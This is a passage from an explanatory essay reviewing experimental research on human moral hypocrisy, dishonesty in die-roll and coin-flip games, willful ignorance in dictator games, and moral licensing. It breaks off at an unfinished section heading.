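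Lönnqvist and colleagues also draw evidence from a questionnaire about people's values. Dictators who used the coin to hide their selfishness tended to place a high value on conformity, as did people in another study who made more obviously insincere claims to morality. Concern for the welfare of people in general, labeled universalism in the questionnaire, predicted moral integrity. The researchers take the link with conformity as a sign that hypocrites want to look good to others. That is plausible, but people who care a lot about other people's rules might also have more need to deceive themselves when they break one.

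The conference version of the paper, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, includes a fourth study, in which hypocrisy fell when people were made more aware of how common it was in the situation. This makes sense if people flip the coin to impress an audience, because an audience that knows the trick won't be impressed by it. Knowing the trick would also make it harder to fool oneself, so the finding fits both explanations.

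### Did the instructions create the gap?

All of this assumes that participants thought they ought to divide the tasks fairly. Fernandez-Dols, Aguilar and colleagues (2010), in *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?*, argue that Batson's instructions placed contradictory demands on participants. Participants were invited to follow a norm of justified self-interest in private, which lets people look after themselves when only one of two people can have the better outcome. They were then expected to endorse "supererogatory" behavior in public, which is admirable but goes beyond duty. A cooperative participant who met both demands would look like a hypocrite.

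Fernandez-Dols and colleagues tested this by removing one demand or the other, and in both cases the "hypocrisy" disappeared. Batson had described his instructions as merely bringing moral standards to mind. If the critics are right, the instructions supplied the standard that participants then failed to meet. In that case premise 3 fails, because a person can have moral integrity and still decline to do more than her duty.

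The criticism is strongest against the simplest version of the experiment, where 16 of 20 women took the better task but only one called this moral. If the women thought the choice was permissible but not admirable, they were not being hypocritical. This account also fits the results from participants who faced a mirror but were given no fairness statement, since most of them did not name an unselfish standard.

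Fernandez-Dols and colleagues' account has the same trouble with the coin as Sie's bracelet argument, since people who feel free to take the better task don't need to flip. They could answer that flipping the coin and then ignoring it is a way to obey both demands. If so, cheating should depend on the experimenter's moral advice, but it doesn't seem to. Defever used Batson's wording, with its statement about fairness, and 43% of those who lost the flip cheated. In the procedure Dong and colleagues describe, the coin was one of three options and nobody recommended it as fair, yet the estimated cheating rate was 38%. The two studies differed in many other ways, but there is no sign here that the advice produced the cheating.

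In a later reply to a critic in the Syndicate symposium, Batson writes that his research is about how people fail their standards even when they and their communities "speak with a clear voice" about what is right, and when there is no strong outside pressure. In the view of Fernandez-Dols and colleagues, however, it was not clear in the laboratory what was right, and much of the pressure came from the experimenter.

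A learner faces the same problem whenever she asks people about their values. The wording of her question can suggest an answer more demanding than anything they feel bound by. If they give that answer, they have not lied, but she will overestimate how much they think they owe others.

### Does rationalizing require integrity?

May argues that people who justify themselves in private must care about being moral, and the timing of their excuses is important to his argument. He thinks people often need to persuade themselves that an act is acceptable before they can give in to temptation. If they have to change their judgment before they can act, then the original judgment was restraining them, whereas an excuse made afterward may only comfort them. He cites a study in which children as young as 8, tempted by a smaller treat in front of them, seemed to lower their opinion of the better treat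 they had wanted to wait for.

Batson can respond with his distinction between valuing a principle for itself and valuing it as a means to seeing oneself as good. In the same Syndicate reply, he doubts that everyone strives toward morality all the time. He adds that people often don't know, or won't admit even to themselves, what is going on when they make moral choices, so their accounts of their motives are poor evidence.

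That last point does little to weaken May's argument, which relies mainly on participants choosing to flip a coin when they could have skipped it. The distinction between valuing fairness and valuing a fair self-image is the better answer, but it requires Batson to concede that a wish to feel moral can produce some of the same behavior as integrity. On his account, that wish can make people give up the better task whenever self-deception fails, as he thinks it did in front of the mirror.

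A more serious problem for May is that he assumes, as Batson does, that the cheats are justifying themselves to themselves. Defever's cheats rated their morality only slightly higher than students who took the better task without flipping, and well below the honest winners. If they were mostly trying to impress the experimenter, as Lönnqvist and colleagues believe, they did little private rationalizing, and May has less to explain. The memory experiments are better evidence for him, because participants altered their recollection only when they had violated their own standard and felt responsible for it, and they did so at a cost to themselves.

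May also questions whether the laboratory results generalize to moral life. He mentions research in which most people cheat a little but not a lot, and he argues that integrity is only one part of good character. A man who visits a friend in the hospital because he cares about him may be acting better than one who goes because it is the right thing to do. Batson agrees that altruism exists and has spent much of his career defending that view. So even if integrity were rare, that would not show that people who break their stated principles are indifferent to others.

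### What each reading predicts

The table sets out a prediction from each reading and the results that bear on it.

| Reading | Prediction | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Impression management | People avoid a coin that they can't rig | Only 4 of 32 dictators chose one, but 80% of coin users in Batson's laboratory let the experimenter flip |
| Self-deception | People cheat less when they can't avoid their own standard | True with a mirror in the 1999 paper, but Defever found no significant effect |
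| Self-deception | People cheat less when they are too busy to invent excuses | True for students holding difficult strings in memory in the study by Sun and colleagues, though they may just have copied the screen |
| Weakness of will | People accept a binding flip when losing is cheap and refuse it when losing is costly | The share who let the experimenter flip fell from 80% to 25% under threat of shocks |
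| Contradictory instructions | The gap disappears without the moral advice | True for Fernandez-Dols and colleagues, but people still cheated at coin flips online |
| Integrity with rationalization | People cheat less when a good excuse is unavailable | Labeling the coin removed one excuse and did not make the flips fair |

These results need more than one explanation. The dictators who all won their private flips seem to have been managing an impression, while the participants who handed the coin to the experimenter seem to have meant to be fair. Each experiment probably included both kinds of people, in proportions that varied with the stakes and the setting. Premise 4 is therefore the weakest part of Batson's argument, because hypocrisy can best explain why some participants cheated without best explaining cheating in general.

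A result that distinguishes Batson's explanation from May's is harder to find. If people want to be fair only to think well of themselves, giving them another reason to think well of themselves should make the coin matter less. Dong and colleagues came close to testing this with their flattering feedback, which did not detectably increase cheating after the flip. This favors May's explanation a little, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

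## How far professed values constrain conduct that no one sees

Most people say it is wrong to lie for money. If they hold that standard only to protect their reputations, it should stop restraining them when nobody can catch them lying. Economists have tested this with games simpler than Batson's coin flip. Participants observe a random result in private, report it, and earn an amount that depends on the report. The money usually comes from the experimenter, so lying isn't unfair to a stranger and the main standard at stake is honesty.

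### Reporting a die roll

Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi designed the best-known version, in which a participant rolls a die in private and reports the result. The participant earns one unit of money for reporting a 1, two for a 2, and so on up to 5, but nothing for a 6. In the coin version, one side pays and the other doesn't. As with Batson's unobserved coin, lying can be detected only in the results of a whole group. Someone who cared only about money would always report the highest-paying result.

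Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. To compare dice with coins and cents with dollars, they put the results on a common scale. For a group that earns at least as much as honest people would, the score is

(*p* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*),

where *p* is the group's average payment, *h* is what honest people would earn on average, and *m* is the most that anyone can claim. A score of 0 means that the group earned no more than honest people would, and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum. If a die pays $1 to $6, honest people average $3.50, so an average payment of $4.25 gives a score of 0.75/2.50, or 0.3.

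The average score across the studies was 0.23, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The size of the prize, which ranged from cents to $50, made almost no difference. People who reported many times claimed less than those who reported once, which suggests that people didn't hold back just because they were slow to notice they could lie.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) found that groups took 31% of the extra money they could have gained by lying in coin tasks, and 30% in die tasks. In a coin task, that percentage is also the estimated share of losers who claimed a win. A die allows smaller lies, since a person who rolls a 1 can claim a 4, and the paper estimates that up to 52% of people lied in die tasks. The share of the possible gain that people take in die tasks can therefore understate how many of them lie.

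The 31% for coins is lower than the roughly 40% of losers who cheated in the larger versions of Batson's experiment, but the gap may not mean much. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a 2023 post on their blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn point out that 48 of the 163 coin results came from a single project, which offered people in 16 countries a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right color. Only 18% lied, perhaps because many didn't want the chocolate. Counting that project once would raise the average share of liars in coin tasks from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors the bloggers had found and still got 30% for coins and 50% for dice, but they agreed that such averages reflect the experiments researchers happened to run.

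### Being honest and seeming honest

These games don't remove reputation completely. An experimenter who sees someone report the best number may suspect a lie, and participants know this. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to separate the wish to be honest from the wish to seem honest. Only two of the models they considered fit all the results, and both include both wishes. In a simple version, the value of making a report is

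*r* − *a* − *b* × *L*(*r*),

where *r* is the payment, *a* is a fixed cost that applies only if the report is false, *b* is how much the person minds suspicion, and *L*(*r*) is the share of people making that report who are lying. The cost *a* would remain even if nobody ever saw the report.

In one test, people reported their draw from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws paid well. The estimated share of people who lied was almost 30 percentage points higher with the 60% urn. A fixed aversion to lying would be the same for both urns, so the difference must have another source. One possible source is that a reported good draw is less suspicious with the 60% urn. If 30% of those with a bad draw lied in both cases, liars would make up 73% of the people who reported a good draw from the 10% urn, but only 17% from the 60% urn.

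In another test, a computer made and recorded the draw. People exaggerated significantly less than when no one else could see the true result, even though the experimenters couldn't identify them. But a wish to seem honest can't be the only thing that limits lying. If it were, people would often all give the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies.

Some of the restraint in these games therefore comes from a concern with appearances, even though nobody can prove that a participant lied. A learner who sees someone tell the truth when a lie would have looked suspicious should expect her to be less honest when a lie would be easy to believe.

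### What individual cheats do

Group averages can't show how individuals cheat. In *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues watched individuals who believed that nobody could see them. They asked people to flip a virtual coin once on their own devices, using either a website the researchers suggested or a similar one. White paid a $5 bonus and black nothing. The researchers secretly owned the suggested website, which recorded every flip. The table covers 93 people in a laboratory and 85 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

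| What the participant did | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Got white and reported it | 44% | 49% |
| Got black and reported it | 22% | 19% |
| Got black, kept flipping until white came up, then reported white | 10% | 3.5% |
| Got black and reported white | 13% | 3.5% |
| Never flipped and reported white | 11% | 25% |

Across both samples, about 42% of the people who flipped and got black the first time cheated, very close to the rate for physical coins. Others cheated by reporting white without flipping, which can't be detected from their reports alone. Their number is approximate, because the researchers counted anyone who reported white within five seconds without visiting the site, and excluded 28 slower people who might have used another coin.

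The people who kept flipping reveal the most about private standards. They earned exactly what a liar earned but went to more trouble to get it, even though they thought nobody was watching. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suggest that a person who lies outright for $5 learns something unpleasant about her own character, while one who ignores an instruction about the number of flips learns less. The standard against lying kept these people from reporting a color they hadn't seen, but not from misleading the experimenter about how they came to see it.

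It is less obvious why someone who is going to lie would flip the coin at all. She may hope for white so that she won't have to lie, or she may sincerely expect to be honest until she sees black, which would be weakness of will. About three-quarters of the online cheats never flipped, so neither explanation applies to them. May takes cheats' fiddling with a coin they could have skipped as evidence that they care about morality. That argument therefore applies much better to cheats in the laboratory than to those online.

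In a second experiment with a die, most people were honest. Among those who did not roll the best number, 64% in the laboratory and 57% online reported what they rolled, as instructed. Some of the others lied without claiming the best number, although that would have been just as safe.

### Retractions and failed replications

Several prominent findings about dishonesty have failed to replicate or been retracted, including some by Dan Ariely and Francesca Gino. In 2012 they and three colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly when they sign at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 a team that included all five failed to reproduce the effect. The following year, the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of the 2012 experiments, which used the mileage that drivers reported to a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely,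 who had obtained those data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. The blog later presented evidence of tampering in data that Gino had handled for another experiment in the paper, and in 2023 *Psychological Science* retracted two other articles that she had co-written. Gino has denied wrongdoing. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

The problems go beyond two researchers. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) analyzed 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in Gerlach and colleagues' meta-analysis. Bartoš estimated that only 38% of the significant results would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. About 69% of the published tests were significant, but his model implies that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published every test they ran. Of the 61 articles with more than one test, 11 had results that looked too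 good to be true.

These figures are more relevant to claims that something makes people lie more or less than to estimates of how much people lie on average. The average also doesn't depend much on Ariely's or Gino's studies. In Abeler and colleagues' collection, the two studies with Ariely or Gino as first author include 492 people, and a larger study that Ariely co-wrote includes 2,179. Together they make up 6% of the sample, too little to overturn the conclusion that people forgo most of what they could gain by lying.

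The Ten Commandments experiment, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely published in 2008, is a more serious loss of evidence on this question. They asked some participants to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books they had read in high school. Participants then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, and some could exaggerate how many they had found. Among those who could cheat, the Commandments group claimed 1.45 fewer solutions on average. The result suggested that people cheat less when they have a moral standard in mind, even if no one can check on them.

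Bruno Verschuere and colleagues organized a registered replication at 25 laboratories in 2018. The main analysis covered 4,674 people at 19 of them. Participants who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 0.11 more solutions than the others, a difference consistent with no effect. Batson's team had also failed to reduce cheating by making social standards more prominent. These results don't show that the standards themselves have no influence, because people who are going to obey a standard may already have it in mind without a reminder.

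### Avoiding the facts

A person can also escape a moral demand by not finding out whether it applies. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this with a dictator game in which one person chooses between two payments. Either of two versions could apply:

| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient | $5 each |
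| Shared interests | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient |

Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes what happened:

1. In the baseline condition, dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's. Option B cost them $1 and gave the recipient $4 more, and 74% chose it.
2. In the hidden-information condition, dictators knew only that each version was equally likely. They could see their own payments, and could find out the recipient's by clicking a button at no cost.
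3. In that condition, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose option A.
4. Of the dictators who clicked and found a conflict, 25% took the selfish option, about the same share as in the baseline.

In a dictator game run by Dana and colleagues, one player chose the payoffs for both. In the hidden-information condition, this player could avoid learning how the choice affected the other. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% in this condition made the fair choice, half the rate in the baseline, where the effects were shown. Dana and colleagues concluded that the preference for fairness in such games is largely illusory. However, the sample was small, and the 37% represents only about 6 of 16 players.

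In a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether people had simply avoided the effort of an extra click. They gave dictators two folders, one of which revealed the recipient's payments, so looking and not looking took the same effort. Even the experimenters couldn't find out who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, but each group had only about nine dictators.

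The effect is smaller in much larger samples, but it persists. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided information about how their choices would affect others. When people could avoid this information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. In a summary of the research, Vu gives the rates as 39% and 55%, and reports that people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who received the information automatically.

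These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people stop being fair when they can avoid knowing the consequences of their choice. Of 100 people who can decide whether to find out, 60 do, and about 62% of them, or 37 people, act altruistically. That leaves only 2 altruistic people among the 40 who don't find out. If the 60 would have acted the same way without the option to avoid knowing, then 18 of the other 40 would have been altruistic had someone told them the consequences. So 16 of the 55 people who would be altruistic if they knew the consequences, or roughly three in ten, stop when they can avoid knowing. The estimate combines experiments with different designs, but it suggests that fairness is an illusion for a minority of the people who display it.

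Caviola and Faulmüller draw a harsher conclusion in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*. They note that dictators in standard games give away about 28% of their money on average, and argue that people mainly pursue self-interest as long as they can still appear fair to others and themselves. However, most people in the willful-ignorance experiments did look, even though not looking would have given them an excuse. The share who care only about what the recipient thinks also seems small. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner in which 701 members of the public decided how to divide either €1,000 or €3,000. When the recipient wouldn't learn the total, 7.6% gave exactly €500 out of €3,000, which would look like half of the smaller sum, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would learn it.

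Another interpretation is that some dictators think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that someone will otherwise lose out. Spiekermann and Weiss found support for this view. Such people have a real standard, but it includes a generous exception for uncertainty that someone who heard only that they value fairness would not know about. The exception would still be hard to defend in this case, because the dictators could have ended their uncertainty with one click.

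People can also adjust the standard instead of avoiding the facts. In an experiment by James Konow that Spiekermann describes, pairs of participants each stuffed ten envelopes, and then one of them, the dictator, divided their joint earnings. The dictators had earned more per envelope only because the experimenter had set the rates that way, and they kept 59% on average. They then divided money between two strangers paid at the same two rates. Among dictators whose choices fit the theory, 39% favored the better-paid stranger, although they had nothing to gain. People who had never divided money for themselves split it equally between the strangers.

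Konow's participants, unlike Batson's in front of the mirror, had a chance to apply their adjusted standard to other people. Many did, so some had probably persuaded themselves that the standard was fair.

### Do people who profess more behave better?

These averages don't show whether people who express stronger moral values behave better than people who express weaker ones. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, combined 111 studies of moral identity and found an average correlation of 0.22 with moral behavior. A correlation of 0 means that one measure doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that the two move together perfectly. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, someone with an above-average moral identity has about a 57% chance of behaving better than average, compared with 50% for a person chosen at random.

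Even this modest correlation of 0.22 is partly based on what people said about their own conduct. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports found stronger correlations than other studies. One likely reason is that people who want to look good, or who have a flattering view of themselves, exaggerate both their values and their good deeds. A learner predicting conduct that no one sees should therefore expect a lower correlation, though probably still above zero.

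What people say they would do can describe a group fairly well. In an online dictator game with 1,195 people, Espín and Jorrat (2025) compared real decisions with hypothetical ones. When the stake was £1, people making hypothetical decisions were not significantly less selfish than those making real ones. But the hypothetical decisions clustered around an equal split, while the real ones varied more. The same pattern appeared when the stake was £5. The hypothetical decisions therefore did not show some of the differences between individuals that are needed to predict how a particular person will act. A £1 stake is also too small to show how people behave when generosity costs them a lot.

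Professional ethicists provide an unusual test, because they study moral standards for a living and often defend demanding ones. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed American ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the professors outside philosophy said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also checked voting records and sent emails that seemed to come from students, to see who would reply. They found no issue on which ethicists clearly behaved better than both of the other groups.

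The link between individual professors' views and conduct varied by topic. Compared with the other groups, ethicists showed the strongest link for voting and the weakest for giving to charity. Their expertise therefore didn't consistently make their stated views a better guide to their conduct.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues. Meat was the exception, since these ethicists condemned eating it more strongly and reported eating less of it. Their views may have changed their diets, but people who already avoid meat may also be more willing to condemn it. The survey also relied on the professors' own reports of what they ate.

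## Moral licensing: whether good deeds excuse later bad ones

Researchers have used surveys of ethicists and studies of moral identity to test whether people with stronger values behave better in general. A person's conduct may also depend on what she did a few minutes earlier. Moral licensing is the proposed effect in which doing a good deed makes a person more likely to act less morally afterward. If the effect is real, an observer who has just seen someone be generous may need to expect less moral behavior from that person's next act.

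Psychologists have reported licensing in experiments on hiring, cheating, charity and green shopping. Large replications have mostly failed to find it, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether it happens when somebody is watching.

### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two accounts of how licensing could work. In the moral credits account, a good deed raises a person's opinion of herself above the level she needs to feel comfortably moral, so she can lapse and still feel that way. In the moral credentials account, the good deed is evidence of her character, which changes how she or other people interpret what she does next.

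Suppose a manager has just promoted a woman. If this earns him credits, he might pad his expenses that evening while still thinking it wrong. If it earns him credentials, he might prefer a man for the next opening and regard his preference as a business judgment, not as wrong, since he has already shown that he isn't sexist.

The accounts also differ about when licensing should occur. Credentials should work only if the two acts are related and the later one is open to interpretation. Promoting a woman, for example, can't make theft look innocent. Credits should carry over from one kind of act to another, although later theorists made an exception for blatant acts that contradict the good deed, because these would make the person look like a hypocrite.

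Anyone trying to learn a person's values would want to know which account is right. Someone who treats past good deeds as credits still holds the standard and is making an exception to it. Someone who treats them as credentials has a different idea of what the standard forbids, so asking about their values would not reveal the problem.

### The hiring experiment

Modern research on licensing began with three experiments at Princeton, which Monin and Miller (2001) reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*. In the second, 132 undergraduates imagined hiring someone for a starting position at a large consulting firm. They chose among five applicants based on each one's photograph, name, college, major and grade average. One applicant was the obvious choice, with an economics degree from a prestigious college and the highest grades. The other four were always white men. The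 strongest applicant was a white woman for some students, a Black man for others, and a white man for the control group.

After a few filler questions, the students made a second decision. Half of them imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. The other half imagined being the police chief of a white rural town, where officers told racist jokes and a Black patrolman had quit within a year because of hostile working conditions. The students then rated whether the job was better suited to one gender or to one ethnicity, depending on the scenario. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored a man or a white person.

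Students whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 in the control group. Monin and Miller's test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.44. Around 83% of the students had picked the star, and excluding the rest widened the gap to 4.9 versus 4.3.

Both averages are close to "no preference," and the later act is not clearly bad. A student might have said that the police job suited a white officer because she thought a Black officer would be miserable there. Monin and Miller designed the scenarios to offer this kind of excuse. They think credentials make people feel secure about not being prejudiced, and so more comfortable saying what they already believed, but don't make anyone want to discriminate.

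If that is right, credentials make a person's statements more informative. An observer would learn more about a man's real opinion of women in the cement trade after giving him a chance to show that he isn't sexist.

The first experiment used a different good deed, rejecting sexist statements. Students judged five statements about women as right or wrong. One group read claims about "most" women, such as that most women are not really smart, which are easy to reject. Another group read the same claims about "some" women. In the cement scenario, the "most" group averaged 4.8, the "some" group 4.3, and students who had read no statements 4.5. Only the men showed the effect. The wording did not have this effect on another 39 men who rated how ambiguous the statements were without rejecting any, so merely reading sexist remarks doesn't explain the result.

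In both experiments, the good deed required very little. Monin and Miller point out that turning down the star applicant would have been self-defeating, so choosing her proves almost nothing about a person's attitude to women. They compare this to organizations that advertise a few minority employees as proof of fairness.

### The opposite prediction

A lot of older research predicts that one good deed leads to another, a pattern called moral consistency. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, people work out what they are like partly by observing what they do. Someone who gives to charity may conclude that she is a charitable person and give again.

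Most of the evidence comes from studies of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a researcher makes a small request and then a larger one. In a 1979 study that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to donate blood.

Studies using the same exercise have produced opposite results. In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues found that people pledged less to charity after writing about themselves using words such as "generous" and "fair." That same year, Karl Aquino and colleagues found that the exercise made people more helpful.

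Researchers have proposed many ways to reconcile such findings. Daniel Effron and Paul Conway suggested that good deeds lead to consistency when they make people think about their moral identity, and to licensing when people think only about the act. Ferguson and colleagues sorted experiments by this distinction and found no reliable difference. A theory that allows both licensing and consistency can fit almost any result unless it predicts which will occur.

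### How the average effect shrank

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who has done a good deed would have about a 59% chance of behaving worse than a random person who hasn't. Published studies tended to report larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests the average was too high.

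In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to estimate how much publication bias had inflated the reported effect. They first corrected the data from a meta-analysis, which listed an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3 because the paper reporting it had mislabeled a statistic. They also merged overlapping results, which left 76 effects with an average of 0.27.

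They then corrected for publication bias in two ways. One method, PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If journals favor significant results, the small studies that reach print will have exaggerated effects. The method fits a line through the results,

*d* = *a* + *b* × *SE*,

where *SE* is a study's standard error, a measure of its imprecision that shrinks as the sample grows. The intercept *a* estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Kuper and Bott obtained *a* = −0.05 and *b* = 1.36. The line therefore predicts an effect of about 0.33 in a study of 50 people, and about 0.04 in a study of 1,000.

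The other method, a selection model, estimates how much less likely nonsignificant results are to become available and adjusts the average accordingly. It gave 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.29. The first method's interval ran from −0.26 to 0.16, so a true effect between 0.06 and 0.16 would fit both.

Kuper and Bott suspect that even 0.18 is too high. The selection model assumed that results counted as successes only if they passed the usual threshold for significance, but some licensing researchers had treated results that narrowly missed it as support. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Kuper and Bott relaxed the threshold to allow for this, and the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower.

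Replications avoid most of these problems because researchers report the results however they turn out. The largest, part of the Many Labs project, repeated the experiment with the sexist statements. Kuper and Bott report that it found a licensing effect of 0.15 among 3,134 people. Ferguson and colleagues put the original effect at 0.87.

Other replications have found no licensing effect. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) repeated Sachdeva's writing exercise with 105 and 150 Dutch students and then with 940 Americans online. People who wrote about their good traits did not give or cooperate less than people who wrote about neutral words in any of the three studies. Around half of the participants had not followed the instructions, for example by writing about somebody else, but the results showed no licensing without them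 either.

The online version also shows how omitting a neutral group can create an apparent licensing effect. People who wrote about their bad traits pledged more than everyone else, while those who wrote about their good traits pledged about as much as the neutral group. If the researchers had compared these two groups without the neutral one, writing about good traits would have seemed to make people pledge less.

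*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a registered report, repeated the hiring experiment with 932 Americans on a crowdsourcing platform and did not replicate the original result. For ethnicity, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants the researchers included. For gender, it was between −0.38 and −0.50, meaning that people who had been able to hire a woman were then less inclined to say that the cement job suited a man.

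Attitudes may have changed since 2001, and fewer people may be willing to say such a thing under any circumstances. That could explain why the licensing effect disappeared, but not easily why it reversed. Xiao and colleagues also tested whether credentials work better when both decisions involve the same kind of prejudice, as the credentials account predicts, and found no evidence that they do. That result does little to help decide between the credits and credentials accounts, since there was no consistent licensing effect to explain.

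All of these teams chose which studies to repeat, so they may have happened to pick weak ones. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues avoided this by choosing studies at random, as they report in *Moral Licensing*, a set of conference slides. They started with 224 articles and kept about 110 studies that had tried to induce licensing and could be run online. Twenty-two doctoral students each repeated one study, with a preregistered plan and 2.5 times as many participants as the original. Some studies had tested for licensing under two conditions, so the team ended up with 25 findings.

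| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two findings out of 25, one of which was only marginally significant. If good deeds never had any effect, each test would still have about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in each direction. Two licensing results could easily be luck, but five consistency results are much harder to attribute to it. However, two of those five came from replicating the same paper, so they are not good evidence that consistency is common.

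The original studies were also so small that their median chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the replication was 11%. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they ran everything online and left out studies that required people to meet in person. If licensing depends on having an audience, online studies may be poorly suited to detecting it.

### Does someone have to be watching?

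Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* that the effect depends on whether people are being observed. Two of them had earlier failed to reproduce licensing online, in Rotella and Barclay's *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*. The 2025 paper is a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The researchers grouped the studies by how closely participants were observed and corrected each group's average for publication bias.

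| Who was watching | Average effect (*g*) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as when participants were alone or online | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Other people in the room, but not directly | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Someone who would see the answers, such as the experimenter | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 would be substantial. Someone who had done a good deed would have about a 64% chance of behaving worse than someone who hadn't.

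Rotella and colleagues favor a reputational explanation. They suggest that a good reputation is easier to keep than to earn, so a person who has impressed an observer can relax a little without losing the observer's respect. Licensing based on a private self-image should occur whether or not anyone is watching. If it occurs only in front of other people, it more likely depends on the observer's opinion of the person than on the person's self-image. This would also fit the behavior of the dictator-game players and coin flippers who seemed to be managing an impression.

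The comparison is mostly between studies. Researchers didn't usually assign participants at random to be watched or left alone, so the studies in which participants were watched may differ from the others in other ways, such as using more convincing good deeds or more tempting opportunities to misbehave. Rotella and colleagues found that observation still mattered after they adjusted for whether a study was online and whether it was published, which rules out those two explanations but leaves many others.

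The estimate for observed participants also comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect. With two groups of 25, a difference must be at least about 0.57 to be significant. If researchers had reported only significant licensing effects from studies of that size, the average would have been above 0.57 even if the true effect were zero. The uncorrected average was 0.65. Rotella and colleagues found only weak signs of publication bias in this group, but tests for it have little power with only 11 results. The interval around their corrected estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.79.

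Experiments that randomly vary the audience would be more convincing, and Monin and Miller's third study did this. They gave 30 students the consulting and police decisions. For some, a second experimenter knocked on the door after the first decision and asked whether there was time for his own questionnaire. These students believed the person reading their answer about the police job wouldn't know they had chosen a Black applicant earlier.

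Students whose second experimenter never learned of their good deed averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 of students who had a single experimenter throughout, and higher than the 4.2 of students who had chosen a white star. If the good deed worked by impressing an observer, it should not have helped with an observer who didn't know about it. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. With about ten students per group, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the first two groups.

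Ferguson and colleagues describe two later experiments with conflicting results. Kirk Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing only when people performed both acts in public, while Greene and Low found it only when the later act was private. In Ferguson and colleagues' own meta-analysis, making the two acts appear to have separate audiences made no reliable difference to licensing. That is a weak test, because many of the single-audience studies were anonymous.

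Some of the other evidence does not fit the reputational account well. Monin and Miller's first two experiments used anonymous written answers, so the finding that started this literature came from a setting where Rotella and colleagues would now expect little or no licensing. The move to online research also cannot explain all the failures, since two of the attempts to repeat Sachdeva's exercise took place in a laboratory. In one, students pledged money to charity and expected the experimenter to e-mail them about it.

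Foot-in-the-door studies are a bigger problem. Someone asks participants for help, so they usually know that another person will hear their answer. If being seen to do good lets people relax, those who grant a small request should be more likely to refuse a large one, but they agree more often. Rotella and colleagues could reply that refusing the same kind of help would look inconsistent, whereas an unrelated lapse would not. That may be true, but then an audience can encourage either licensing or consistency, and knowing that someone is watching is not enough to predict which.

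The reputational account is still the best available explanation of why moral licensing once appeared reliably but vanished in online studies, if the effect was ever real. Testing it would take a large preregistered experiment that randomly assigns people to do both acts in front of the same observer, different observers, or no one.

### Which acts come first, and who chose them

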